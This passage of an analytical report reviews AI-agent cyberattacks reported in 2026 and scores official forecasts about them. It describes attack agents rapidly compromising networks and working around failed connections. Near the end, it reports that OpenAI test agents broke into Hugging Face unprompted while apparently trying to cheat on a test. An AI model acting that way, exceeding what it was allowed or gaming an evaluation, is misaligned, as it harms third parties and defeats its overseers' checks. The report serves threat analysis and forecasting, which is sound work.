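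Japanese investigators then looked for more of these servers. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that they have found around 1,000 since October, most of which hosted tools such as ARTEX. One attacker can rent many servers, so the number of attackers may be smaller than the number of suspected attack machines.

The FBI warned American organisations about ARTEX in November, after its original developer had withdrawn it. The bureau had examined servers controlled by attackers and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are fairly capable and cheap and have few safeguards. Many attackers were therefore using models well behind the ones that beat AISI's hardest range. A related DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, had never completed even The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. If attackers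 got into real companies with models about this capable, many real targets must be easier to enter than The Last Ones was to complete.

### Thirteen minutes inside an internet provider

On 1 December, Microsoft published a much more detailed account of a single intrusion, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026). It describes how attackers broke into an unnamed internet service provider through a custom-built web application on a server reachable from the internet.

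According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the operation was querying customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. After 13 minutes it had placed web shells on three more servers. When it could not connect directly to the outside, it found a server that could and routed its traffic through that one. Much of this happened in parallel, with some parts collecting data while others spread to new machines.

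A few hours passed between the first recovered contact with the attackers' console and containment. Microsoft warned that these times exclude any preparation before the first event it could see. The attackers might have studied the application for weeks, in which case the seven minutes would measure only how fast they carried out a plan.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that AI was involved. The compromised machines were communicating with an internet address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console, which ties the operation to that tool. The operation also kept correcting itself. It changed the account or route after a failed login, and when one of its own programs misread some data, it repaired the program and continued. Conventional attack software can run quickly and in parallel, but it rarely repairs itself after an unexpected result.

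However, a person at the console could have ordered some of those repairs. Microsoft acknowledged that the link to the console doesn't show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities". Decipher attributes the repairs to the agent, which is plausible but goes beyond Microsoft's evidence. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not call the intrusion fully autonomous.

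The provider's defences were at least partly effective. Direct connections to the attackers failed, perhaps because of a firewall rule, and the intrusion was over within hours. But the operation got around the failed connections within minutes and reached customer records long before anyone contained it. A security team that took an hour to investigate an alert would have been too late to protect those records.

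Microsoft had seen similar behaviour in seven other intrusions. *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* (Geller, 2026) calls these "likely AI-enabled". The victims included a government body, a national rail operator, a retailer and two universities. The evidence in these cases is the pattern of behaviour, which is weaker than the direct link to a console at the internet provider.

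The security company ThreatBook, which had acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued the open-source version in late November because of the abuse. This probably came too late to affect existing users much. In the month before Microsoft's report, the attackers behind this intrusion had already replaced CyberStrikeAI with a renamed copy of ARTEX on the same servers.

### Five cases in Switzerland

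Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks by AI agents in the last week of November. Its director, Florian Schütz, told the public broadcaster SRF that there had been five attacks and that four had succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and telecommunications companies, and two of those three succeeded. None caused major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

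The agency confirmed that agents were involved but did not publish the evidence or name the victims or attackers. Two days before Schütz's interview, it had said in an advisory that the attackers had got into the victims' systems in every case known at the time. It did not explain why the count had changed. The most likely reason is that another organisation reported a failed attack in between.

The advisory mentioned ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of attack agents, but the agency did not say the attackers had used either in the five Swiss cases. The agency described agents in general as running many attacks in parallel and switching methods when a defence responds. It is unknown how much of this happened in the Swiss cases, and how much people directed.

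### The cases side by side

| Case | Evidence of AI control | Human role | Target's defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential harvesting, second quarter | Prompt and instructions for several agents | Chose the goal and prepared the playbooks | Unclear | Thousands of credentials in under six hours |
| Thai finance ministry, July | Investigators found the agent in the middle of its work | Probably supplied tools and stolen passwords | Unclear | Survey of the ministry's network |
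| PaperCut campaign, after late August | Investigators' judgement that models built the exploits | Unclear | Flaws had been public for four days | Hundreds of organisations hit |
| exploit_agent, reported in November | The system itself, found on a server | Installed it, supplied keys and probably chose the kind of target | Sites slow to install patches | Break-ins, number unclear |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, October | Uniform reports on every target | Ran the platform | Unclear | At least 19 organisations probed |
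| Internet provider, reported in December | Link to a CyberStrikeAI console and rapid self-correction | Unclear | Direct outward connections failed; containment within hours | Customer records reached, three more servers compromised |
| Swiss cases, November | Agency's confirmation, without published evidence | Unknown | Unclear | Four of five attacks succeeded |

The defences column has the least information. Without knowing what an agent had to overcome, we can't say whether a successful attack was harder or easier than one on a laboratory range. The internet provider case is the only one in which the public details show an operation running into an obstacle and getting around it.

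Most of the cases involve many targets at once, which requires little communication between agents. The internet provider case is the best example of work across several hosts in one network. No case shows that a team of agents achieved something a single agent couldn't have.

### What investigators get to see

Four of the five Swiss attacks succeeded, but this doesn't show that such attacks usually succeed, because the agency's count depends on what organisations notice and report. The small and medium-sized companies among the five reported the attacks voluntarily, and any organisation is more likely to notice a break-in than a failed attempt.

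This effect can be enormous. If the true success rate is *s*, and organisations report a share *a* of successful attacks and a share *b* of failed ones, the success rate among reported attacks is:

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose attackers try 1,000 organisations and succeed at ten. If 40% of the victims and 0.1% of the others report it, the agency will hear of about four successes and one failure. The success rate among reported cases would be 80%, the same as in Switzerland, even though the true rate was 1%. These numbers are invented, and the actual rate could be much higher than 1%, but we can't work it out from five reported cases.

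Another bias makes attackers look less skilled than they are. Investigators learned about exploit_agent, the Thai operation and all three of TrendAI's cases from servers that the attackers had left open. People who make that mistake are probably careless in other ways too. Google's observation that agents are noisy may be true of agents in general, but it may also arise because investigators mostly find the noisy ones. Investigators might miss an attacker who used a strong model patiently and secured the server, or mistake them for an ordinary human intruder.

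Nearly all the detailed accounts come from companies that sell security products or services, including Google, Microsoft, TrendAI, GMO and Hunt.io. On the day it reported exploit_agent, Google promoted its AI defence product in a post titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). That title goes well beyond the evidence, which was one system that automated the start of an attack.

These companies have nonetheless published caveats that make their accounts less dramatic, and these deserve extra weight because they don't help sales. Microsoft said it couldn't tell what the AI had done, TrendAI described one attacker who barely used AI, and Google said in September that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks.

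Several government agencies, which have no products to sell, described the same trend within days of each other. Italy's national response team reported that in cases it had observed directly, AI-directed agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported similar attacks that exploited old weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code and systems that required no login. The agencies' agreement makes it unlikely that security companies invented the trend. Their reports are less helpful for judging how autonomous the agents were, because the agencies published fewer technical details than the companies did.

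### Which attack was first?

Google, Anthropic and ESET have each announced firsts in attackers' use of AI. ESET called PromptLock the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university prototype. In 2025, Anthropic reported the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, in which people still approved the main steps. Google announced the first zero-day developed with AI in May, and in November the first case in which attackers automated every step from finding a flaw to breaking in.

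These claims can all be right because each uses a different definition. Google's November claim depends on three conditions: a language model did the work, nobody had to approve it, and the attacker intended it. The first condition excludes computer worms, which were breaking into machines unattended in 1988. The third excludes OpenAI's test agents, which got into Hugging Face in July without anyone directing them and went much further inside the target than exploit_agent is known to have gone.

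The "first" case is also just the first that somebody found and recognised, so the practice may have begun earlier. Google reported in September that it had seen no fully autonomous pipeline, and two months later it reported one. Attackers may have begun using such systems during those two months, or investigators may have been slow to find them.

### Have attacks increased?

According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 a month in the earlier part of the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. If zero-days came to light independently at a steady 11 a month, about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. But they aren't independent, because attackers sometimes use flaws together, as they did with the two PaperCut flaws, and a single busy group can add several to the total. One month is also too short to establish a trend.

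Officials said in September and again in November that attacks had not risen in step with the number of flaws discovered. The figures for most of 2026 are consistent with this. In May, 21 organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview published serious flaws at about 3.6 times their 2025 rate. The number of exploited zero-days rose less, to about 1.4 times the 2025 average in the earlier part of the year and 2.75 times in August. The comparison is rough, since those 21 organisations were searching unusually hard, but it suggests that defenders found and fixed many flaws that attackers never used.

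Google's count of zero-days is a poor measure of attacks. A flaw that attackers used against one ministry counts the same as one they used against 10,000 companies, and the total includes flaws that people found without AI. The count also would not show a rise in the methods that attackers with agents seem to prefer, which don't require zero-days. Exploit_agent attacks flaws that already have a patch, and TrendAI and the British agency describe agents that look for default passwords and badly configured systems.

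A more direct indication came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which said in late November that it had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. This points the other way from the officials' statements, but both could be true if attackers were using AI for attacks that they would previously have carried out by hand. For example, AI-assisted attacks could rise fivefold, from 20 a month to 100, while the total rose by 2%, from 1,000 to 1,020.

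Some of the rise may also come from better detection. Until the autumn, few investigators knew what an ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI server looked like. Once they did, they could recognise attacks they would earlier have attributed to people. The Swiss agency reported that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October. This shows that attackers had more tools to choose from, but not that they carried out more attacks, because some tools may go unused and one popular tool can be behind thousands of attacks.

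## Predictions of when such attacks become routine, and how they fared

By late 2026, attackers were clearly using AI agents, but whether this had become routine depends on how "routine" is defined. Governments and companies have predicted the spread of AI attacks since at least January 2024, but most never said what evidence would prove them right or wrong.

### What "routine" could mean

A method of attack might count as routine once it accounts for a certain share of incidents. In the year to 31 August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). If "routine" meant one in ten, AI agents would have to run about 34 of the 337, or eight of the 80. The figures don't show how many of these attacks were run by AI agents.

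Constantin adds that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. AI could still have been involved, because an agent that logs in with a stolen password belongs in the same category as a person who does.

Whether such attacks are routine also depends on how many separate groups carry them out. If one gang ran hundreds of attacks with a single system, the police could end them all by arresting its members, but if fifty groups used agents, the attacks would continue after any one group was arrested. Investigators have mostly counted servers and incidents rather than groups, but the free tools ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI turned up in so many places in autumn 2026 that more than a few groups were probably using them.

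GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the hardened network that AISI simulated, cost $168. If an attacker paid that for every attempt and broke into one company in 1,000, each success would cost $168,000. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025. A victim's losses are not the attacker's income, but a gang that extorted even 1% of that sum would make a large profit. Cost is therefore probably not what holds attackers back, though this doesn't show that anyone is carrying out such attacks.

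The most important measure for a well-run organisation is how often AI agents succeed against defended targets, but nobody has measured how often they beat a human security team.

Whether such attacks are routine depends on which of these measures is used. By the end of 2026, many groups were probably letting agents carry out parts of attacks regularly, but there is no sign yet that agents run a tenth of serious attacks from the first survey to the final goal without human involvement.

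### What the NCSC means by "unlikely"

The NCSC has made more of these predictions than anyone else. Its formal assessments express probability in fixed terms from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
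| Almost certain | 95% or more |

In conversation, people often use "unlikely" to mean a chance of one in ten or less. But on the yardstick, about three in ten of the events the NCSC calls unlikely should happen, so if one of them happens, that is weak evidence of bad forecasting.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is:

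(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast, the middle of the "unlikely" range, scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% will score 0.21 on average, while one who says 5% to sound confident will average 0.27, where lower is better. The confident forecaster scores better the 70% of the time that the event doesn't happen, but much worse when it does.

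### The NCSC's forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (24 January 2024) predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It judged more advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025" and assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the two years.

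The forecast about advanced uses covered only 11 months, and no known case contradicts it. The agents researchers tested in 2024 attacked single websites in laboratories.

The forecast about volume is harder to check. The NCSC suggested that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. But attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as a war or a rise in the price of the cryptocurrencies that ransomware gangs collect.

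The NCSC also estimated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. For lateral movement, it expected "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals, and none for novices. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign suggests that the estimate for states was too low. About 20 months after the forecast, Claude was trying stolen passwords on other systems inside victims' networks, and Anthropic believed it was doing the work of a whole team. The NCSC counted greater efficiency as uplift, so this qualifies even though the spies could presumably have done the work themselves.

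The estimate for novices looks more accurate. RAND's trial, which ended in January 2026, found that chatbots made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack chain, although it didn't isolate lateral movement.

The most relevant forecast here is in the NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. The NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", which on the yardstick means a 25–35% chance. It expected that skilled attackers would need to stay involved, but also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

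It is unclear whether this forecast, which runs "to 2027", ends at the start or the end of that year. In 2024, the NCSC used "to 2025" in an assessment covering the two years to January 2026, so the phrase seems to include the final year. If the NCSC used it the same way in 2025, the forecast runs until the end of 2027.

Several of the NCSC's other forecasts from May 2025 were largely accurate. The NCSC was almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws in systems without the latest updates, which is what exploit_agent does. It also thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI tools made for penetration testing and offer the tools to others as a service. Attackers did adopt such tools in 2026, though the best-known ones were free and attackers had little to get around.

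### Predictions for 2026

Four weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, Google Cloud published its staff's predictions for 2026 in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (deSouza, 2025). Crystal Lister, a security adviser at the company, predicted the "first sustained, automated campaigns" in which attackers use AI agents to find and exploit flaws "faster than human defenders can patch". Lister gave no probability, but wrote that "we'll see" these campaigns, which suggests near certainty. A 95% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.0025 if the campaigns happened and 0.90 if they didn't.

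Lister's forecast and the NCSC's from seven months earlier could both be right, although Lister's sounds much bolder. Lister's is about finding and exploiting flaws, which is the start of an attack, while the NCSC's is about whole attacks.

Exploit_agent, which Google reported in November 2026, fits most of the prediction, because it could attack newly patched flaws before organisations installed the updates, without anyone's approval. The word "sustained" is harder to judge, because Google didn't say how long the system had operated or how many organisations it broke into. Google was also judging its own prediction, and it sells protection against the threat it predicted.

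Sri Gourisetti, another Google adviser, predicted "malware bloat", a flood of AI-written malicious code that doesn't work. The hundreds of mostly useless exploits that followed the PHP patches in October were close to this. A third colleague, Bob Mechler, wrote that "we may witness" the first major AI-driven breach, but because he said "may", no outcome could have proved him wrong.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February. TechInformed quotes its finding that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. The reasons included agents issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of their situation and failing to recover from simple errors. The report also found that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported".

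These statements described the present, but organisations planning for the year ahead could easily have relied on them. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, which arguably wasn't reliable. By December, two OpenAI models were reliable on a harder network, succeeding in all 23 of their finished runs. The failures that the review listed resemble those that Singer and colleagues saw in models from early 2025. A review of published research describes models that are already old when it appears, which matters a great deal when, by AISI's measurements, capability was doubling every few months.

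In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier AI could transform both offensive and defensive cyber operations within months rather than years (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

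That could support the warning or count against it, depending on what qualifies as a transformation. The tests and attacks of the following months make its urgency look justified, but the warning can't be scored because "could" is consistent with any outcome.

### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

In a 2026 lecture at RUSI, a British defence think tank, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, predicted that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). Much of this happened within the year. The PaperCut campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and Italian officials described agents breaking into a large number of systems within hours. Whether the forecast has fully come true depends on whether "legacy" means any system without the latest updates or only obsolete ones.

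On 3 November, the NCSC published its annual review and an assessment with projections to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that by 2028 China, Russia and other states would "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals", as Constantin quotes it. This is the only official forecast here that refers to routine attacks, and it doesn't specify what "routinely" or "AI cyber" means. In May 2025, the NCSC had already been almost certain that attackers were using AI to study victims and write basic malware, so if those uses count, the forecast had come true before it was published.

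O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reports that the NCSC expected attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques. It did not expect them to hand whole operations over to AI. Most of the real cases known by December fit this prediction, as they involved agents doing ordinary things quickly and against many targets.

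O'Sullivan also reports Horne's warning that incidents could soon rise to an unprecedented degree, which Horne called "a real prospect". That phrase isn't one of the yardstick's terms, but the next annual review will at least show whether the number of incidents rose.

### The two-year warning on infrastructure

News reports focused on another forecast from the same day. According to Constantin, the NCSC considered it highly likely that by 2028 a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, referred more broadly to "AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". That wording would also cover espionage and sabotage, and its deadline could be as late as November 2028, about ten months later than a deadline at the start of that year.

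A probability of 80–90% sounds alarming, but the forecast needs only one such attack to come true. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* gives a rough idea of how many opportunities there will be. At that rate, British infrastructure would face 960 attacks in two years from hostile states alone. If each had the same small, independent chance *x* of involving AI-powered ransomware, the chance of at least one would be:

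1 − (1 − *x*)⁹⁶⁰

This reaches 80% when *x* is about 0.17%, or one attack in 600. The real calculation would be different, since most ransomware comes from criminals, while state attackers usually have other aims. But it shows that the NCSC can, without contradiction, expect such an attack and expect attacks of this kind to be rare.

The forecast will be hard to score unless the NCSC defines "AI-powered" malware. PromptLock, the university prototype, called a language model while it ran. Attackers can also have a model write ordinary malware in advance, which leaves much less evidence, so such an attack may already have happened without anyone recognising it.

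Three weeks later, Swiss officials confirmed that attackers using AI agents had breached two operators of critical infrastructure, which makes the broader warning look reasonable. These breaches don't settle the narrower forecast, because they were not in Britain and the officials did not describe them as ransomware.

### The response to Zero Energy

On 1 December, four weeks after its annual review, the NCSC responded to AISI's results in a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, from an IT news site, reports that the NCSC advised organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours. The NCSC also said that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, which would include its own forecast of May 2025.

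The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections, but it did not treat the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation". It thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

Neither part of that forecast is precise enough to score. "Possible" is not a term on the yardstick, and if it means "realistic possibility", it covers everything from 40% to 75%. A "proportion" of networks might be 1% or half. AISI's earlier tests had already shown that models could take over small, weakly defended networks, so 1% would not be surprising.

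Another forecast from the post is much easier to check. The NCSC says open-weight models will "likely" reach comparable cyber capability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, they would reach it between March and May 2027. Even with a ten-month gap, the longest that AISI measured for most of 2025, they would reach it by September, so "likely" seems cautious.

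The caution may be justified. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed The Last Ones within about three months of the first closed model to do so, but it couldn't exploit any of the 41 browser flaws that the institutes tested it on. Zero Energy required original research and new tools, so open-weight models may take longer to catch up on that kind of network. A developer or institute could find out by running the next open-weight models on Zero Energy.

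### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

How soon these attacks become common, and how much damage they do, depends partly on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders currently can't. Martin reports that Chismon began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

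An attacker's agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded, because an exploit either works or fails. Defenders often can't tell, because a quiet week may mean that their measures worked or that nobody attacked. AISI's tests support this part of the argument, since extra computing helped models most on tasks where they could check their own work.

Mistakes also have worse consequences for defenders than for attackers. A failed exploit may not harm the attacker at all, but a defender works on systems that people are using. A patch can cut off staff working from home, and a bad firewall rule can stop a company taking orders. Chismon therefore thinks that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which removes much of AI's speed. The AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did such damage on the larger network, where they stopped the attacker completely but also made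 every server unreachable.

Francis deSouza, president of Google Cloud's security products, was more optimistic in December 2025, writing that AI agents "can give defenders a speed advantage we haven't had in years". deSouza expected agents to spot unusual activity, analyse it and begin a response, leaving people to make the difficult decisions. deSouza had a commercial reason to say so, but the prediction doesn't contradict Chismon's argument much, since Chismon also recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence.

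Defenders have a stronger case in software development, where they can test their work before anyone depends on it. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws. TechInformed reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of the total. A developer can check that a patch stops the exploit and that the program still passes its tests, so this work has the clear signal that Chismon says defence often lacks. Because the flaws were artificial, the results may not fully apply to real software.

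Organisations still have to install patches for the software they use, and exploit_agent took advantage of the delay. If AI helps developers release twice as many patches but companies install them no faster, attackers will have more flaws to choose from at any moment. In the long run, software with fewer flaws should favour defenders, but until then, releasing patches faster may help attackers against organisations that are slow to install them.

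O'Sullivan reports that the British government has promised £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a project to build AI agents that detect and respond to threats, and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses across the economy. AISI worked with the NCSC on *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which is about how AI could make systems harder to attack and threats easier to detect. But Chismon warns that organisations can't yet rely on agents to defend them and shouldn't wait until they can.

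Some researchers worry more about the effect on relations between states. In *Foreign Affairs*, Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argued that autonomous agents could speed up and multiply cyber operations enough to destabilise global security, as a guest commentary for RUSI notes. An increase in attacks could then be dangerous even if defenders stopped most of them, because a government might have to respond before it knew who was responsible.

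The NCSC's May 2025 assessment gives the most convincing answer on who gains. The NCSC thought it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept pace with AI and a large proportion that fell behind, and saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI defences by 2027. Cases from 2026 fit this well. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which its maintainers had repeatedly checked with AI, while an attacker in Japan stole data through a server that still had its default login.

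### Which attack would count?

The NCSC's May 2025 forecast contains the clearest probability estimate and is the most directly relevant to fully autonomous attacks. By December 2026, several cases had met some of its conditions.

| Case | Fully automated? | End-to-end? | Advanced? | Real attacker and target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No, people approved major steps | Nearly | Mostly standard tools | Yes |
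| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, included unknown flaws | Real target, but nobody ordered the attack |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Yes, once running | Known only as far as the break-in | Doubtful, used patched flaws | Yes |
| Internet provider, reported December 2026 | Unclear | Mostly | Unclear | Yes |
| Zero Energy, reported December 2026 | Yes | Yes, from a network connection | Yes | No |

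The Hugging Face attack comes closest to qualifying, because agents carried it out from start to finish with nobody directing them. The same facts could give a 30% forecast a score of 0.49 if the attack counts, or 0.09 if it doesn't and nothing else qualifies before the deadline.

There is a good argument for excluding the OpenAI case, because the NCSC was assessing what hostile states and criminals would do, while OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test. The agents also had a research model and a computing budget that few attackers could match. However, an intrusion that nobody directed is no less dangerous to the victim.

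"Advanced" is just as open to interpretation. It might refer to the technique, in which case using an unknown flaw would qualify, or to the target, in which case an attack on a factory-set password would never qualify, however well the agent coordinated it. Security professionals also use the word for attackers who stay hidden in a network for months. No known autonomous attack has done this, and KBY Technologies notes that AISI's results don't show whether a model could.

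The forecast's two sentences are best judged separately. The prediction that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely is still undecided, because no attacker is known to have deliberately run one from start to finish. But the NCSC also wrote that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop", and that claim about what AI can do without them no longer holds after the Hugging Face attack and Zero Energy.

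An average score over all the NCSC's forecasts would hide this. Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment include the words "almost certainly", and the forecast about full automation isn't among the six. If a forecaster gives nine easy predictions a 97% chance and one hard prediction 30%, and all ten events happen, the average Brier score is 0.05. That is much better than the 0.25 from giving every event a 50% chance, even though the forecaster thought the only hard-to-predict event was unlikely.

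A forecast that people could score would specify the conditions in advance. For example, an agency might give a probability that, by the end of 2027, investigators will confirm that at least three separate groups have stolen data from organisations with a security team on duty, in attacks where nobody approved any step after launch. Investigators might still disagree about the evidence, but they would be judging it against the same conditions.

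The table gives the verdicts as of early December 2026.

| Prediction | Stated probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out, as none came to light |
| NCSC, January 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Too vague to score, as other causes could explain a rise |
| NCSC, January 2024: minimal help with lateral movement for states within two years | None | Overtaken, if Anthropic's account is right |
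| NCSC, May 2025: AI helps attackers exploit known flaws by 2027 | Almost certain | Borne out |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to 2027 | Unlikely | Undecided |
| NCSC, May 2025: skilled attackers need to stay in the loop to 2027 | None | Overtaken |
| Google, December 2025: first sustained, automated campaigns in 2026 | None, but worded as certain | Borne out, on a loose reading of "sustained" |
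| Google, December 2025: AI agents can give defenders a speed advantage | None | Too vague to score |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026: AI can't reliably carry out long attacks alone | None, a description of the present | Overtaken |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: AI could transform cyber operations within months | None | Too vague to score |
| NCSC chief executive, 2026: attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | Borne out early, if "legacy" includes unpatched systems |
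| NCSC, November 2026: states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Too vague to score |
| NCSC, November 2026: ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Undecided |
| NCSC, November 2026: attackers mainly speed up existing techniques, to 2028 | None | Undecided, but consistent with most cases so far |
| NCSC, December 2026: newest models could break into a proportion of British company networks | "Possible – perhaps likely" | Too vague to score |
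| NCSC, December 2026: open-weight models reach comparable capability during 2027 | Likely | Undecided |
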